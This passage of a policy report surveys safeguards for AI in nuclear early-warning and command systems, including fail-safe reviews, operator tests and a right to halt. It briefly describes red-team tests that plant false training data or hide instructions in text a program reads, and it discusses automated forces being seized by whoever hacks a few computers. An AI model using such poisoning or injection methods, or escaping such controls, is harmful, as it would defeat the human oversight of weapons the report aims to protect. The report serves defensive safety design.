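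| Malfunction | Fail-safe reviews | Reviewers from outside the command | Weak points in the design, before anything breaks |
| Design failure | Separate data and methods | The team building each warning channel | One learned mistake affecting every channel |
| Design failure | Tests on unfamiliar conditions | Testers who did not build the program | Wrong answers about events missing from the training data |
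| Design failure | Reported uncertainty | Developers and display designers | Confident answers about signals the program cannot classify |
| Design failure | Bans in named functions | Legislators or defence ministers | AI doing jobs in which an error would be too dangerous |
| Weak human oversight | Exercises with planted errors | Exercise staff from outside the team | Officers accepting a wrong output |
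| Weak human oversight | A right to halt | The officers who assess warnings | A doubtful output triggering the next step |

### Isolation and fail-safe reviews

Redundancy requires buying spare equipment, and its main limitation is that identical spares have the same design flaws. Isolation costs less but makes systems less convenient to use. For AI, isolation means having a separate test site, like the one the Air Force built for NORAD, and limiting where a program can send its output. For example, a maintenance program might read data from every missile but have no connection to the warning screens. The objection to isolation is that officers want their data in one place, which tools such as Pathfinder are meant to provide.

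Kimball also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could easily detect a launch command from a program that has no authority to send one, but the more likely danger is a misleading paragraph in an intelligence report, which would be much harder to detect.

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for AI-informed fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems, meant to minimise the chance of accidental or unauthorised use. Williams argues that AI may have invalidated three assumptions that earlier reviewers could make: that systems largely behave as designed, that human judgement is central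 and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Williams also wants governments to find out where they already use AI, including in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting outside nuclear command.

A review of this kind could begin by listing every program whose output can reach the president. For each program, the reviewers would work out what happens if it stops or reports a wrong result with high confidence, and which remaining checks do not depend on it. Such a review before June 1980 could have found that NORAD's line-test message had the same format as an attack warning, even if no one had predicted that a chip would fail.

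The biggest burden would probably be on the time of a few qualified people. Williams writes that the builders of the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. The main objection to these reviews is that software changes faster than reviewers can examine it. If they reviewed a model every five years and developers retrained it every three months, they would examine one version in 20. A state could require a shorter review after each retraining, but this would delay corrections as well as new mistakes. The results would also be secret, so a good review would do little to reassure a rival.

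### Safeguards against design failures

Warning channels are less likely to make the same mistake if they are developed with separate data and methods. A state could, for example, use a neural network for its satellites but keep rule-based software for its radars, since the two would tend to make different errors. Separating the data lowers accuracy, because each team has fewer examples to train on and records of real launches are already scarce. Developers could still build another program that used all the data, provided that officers did not treat its agreement with the other channels as independent confirmation.

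Testers can see how a classifier handles unfamiliar events by withholding one type of event from its training data. For example, they could train it without any research rockets and then test it on research rockets. They could repeat this with satellite launches, sunlit clouds and volleys of unarmed missiles. To be 95% confident that the classifier misreads fewer than one unfamiliar event in 1,000, they would need to test it on about 3,000 such events without a mistake. They would have to simulate most of these, which is expensive, and they can only simulate events they think of.

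A simpler safeguard is to have the system report its uncertainty. A classifier should be able to label a signal "unknown", and the screen should show the base rate behind any percentage. An "unknown" is better than a confident guess, but only if officers can work from the sensor data themselves. Critics usually object that the program would give this answer most often in a crisis, when officers most want a definite one.

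A ban has to name specific tasks, because a ban on "AI" might cover the rule-based software that has handled missile warning for decades. For example, a legislature could prohibit the use of a learned model to authenticate an order or raise the alert level. McGuire, who opposes a general ban, would probably accept a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

A ban gives up whatever the software would have done better than people. It can also fail if the work moves elsewhere, for instance to an analyst outside nuclear command who writes reports with a language model. Governments could therefore also require any text written with AI to carry a label all the way to the president. Such a label would have given the officers planning to board the Chinese ship an early reason to check the report.

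### Testing the software and its users together

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard set of tests for AI in American nuclear systems. Strategic Command would write them with two Pentagon policy offices, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would then apply them. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves trade-offs in the nuclear programme.

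The first group of tests would measure how often a program presents false content as fact, using data similar to what it would handle in service. The second would test how readily real operators accept the program's mistakes, including when they are tired, distracted or hurried. In the third, testers would attack the program, for instance by planting false training data or hiding instructions in the text it reads.

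Tests with operators may be the most valuable, because a program can pass every technical test and still mislead the people who use it.

The proposal includes no cost estimate. The tests would need classified data, cleared staff and many hours of operators' time, but they should cost little compared with the $1.7 trillion or more that the federation cites for modernising American nuclear forces over 30 years. A more serious problem is that Strategic Command would help write the standard, apply it and then use the software it had approved, so it would have an interest in passing a tool it wanted. The proposal also doesn't specify how bad a result must be to keep a program out of service, so a poor score might lead only to a warning in a file.

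### Three safeguards from nuclear command

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) warns that automated armed forces could come under the control of whoever commands or hacks a few computers. Nuclear states have long faced a similar problem, because a few people control enormous force. Torges recommends adapting three of their safeguards for military AI in general, and these are also useful for judging AI within nuclear command.

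Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders. Military engineers provide it through codes and protected communications, which would stop a forged launch order. These safeguards slow orders somewhat and need upkeep, and a lost code can block a real order. The main objection is that they do not stop a genuine order based on a false warning.

Containment limits the damage one compromised part can do. Suppose one program sends target data to 400 missiles. Replacing it with ten separate programs, each serving 40, would limit the effect of a break-in at one site to 40 missiles. But engineers would have more systems to maintain, and commanders would find it harder to coordinate their forces. The ten programs would also have to differ, or a mistake they had all learned would still affect all 400 missiles.

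Soundness of command is a check on orders from the top. A state can require more than one party to agree before committing the force, or let subordinates refuse an order on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges expects commanders to resist this safeguard because it limits their power, and it usually can't be adopted without their agreement. They have no such reason to resist the other two safeguards, which protect their control.

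In the United States, soundness of command would mean requiring a second official to approve a launch. This would limit the president's sole authority to order one, so it would need a law or the president's consent. It would also delay a launch, and an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the second official or cutting off their communications. To protect against a false warning, the second official would need more than the president's briefing, such as a separate line to the officers reading the raw sensor data.

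### Planted errors and a right to halt

Exercises with planted errors are the most direct test of whether officers would catch a program's mistake. They need isolated equipment and controllers who can stop the exercise at once, because the false alarm of November 1979 came from a test. They also take a lot of staff time. At one planted error a month, a team would need almost five years to catch the necessary 59 in a row. Commanders could get an answer sooner by pooling the results of several teams, but the pooled result would describe the teams' average and might hide a weak team.

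The main objection to these exercises is that officers who expect planted errors might dismiss a real attack as another test. Mixing in simulated attacks would reduce this danger.

A right to halt would let any officer who assesses warnings suspend a program's output without asking permission. The suspended output could not start a conference, raise the alert level or reach the president as a confirmed warning until someone had checked it against the direct sensor data.

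Giving this right to more people catches more errors but also stops more sound warnings. Suppose that five officers each halt half of all false outputs and one in 100 sound warnings. If their judgements are independent, at least one officer will halt about 97 per cent of the false outputs (1 − 0.5⁵) and about 5 per cent of the sound warnings (1 − 0.99⁵). The first figure would be lower in practice, because officers who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things.

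Even a short halt might use up much of a president's seven minutes in a real attack. Officers would lose less time if they could switch immediately to the direct sensor feed, so they would need to practise working without the program. After the dismissals that Blair describes, few officers would use their right to call a halt unless the military protected those who halted a correct warning in good faith.
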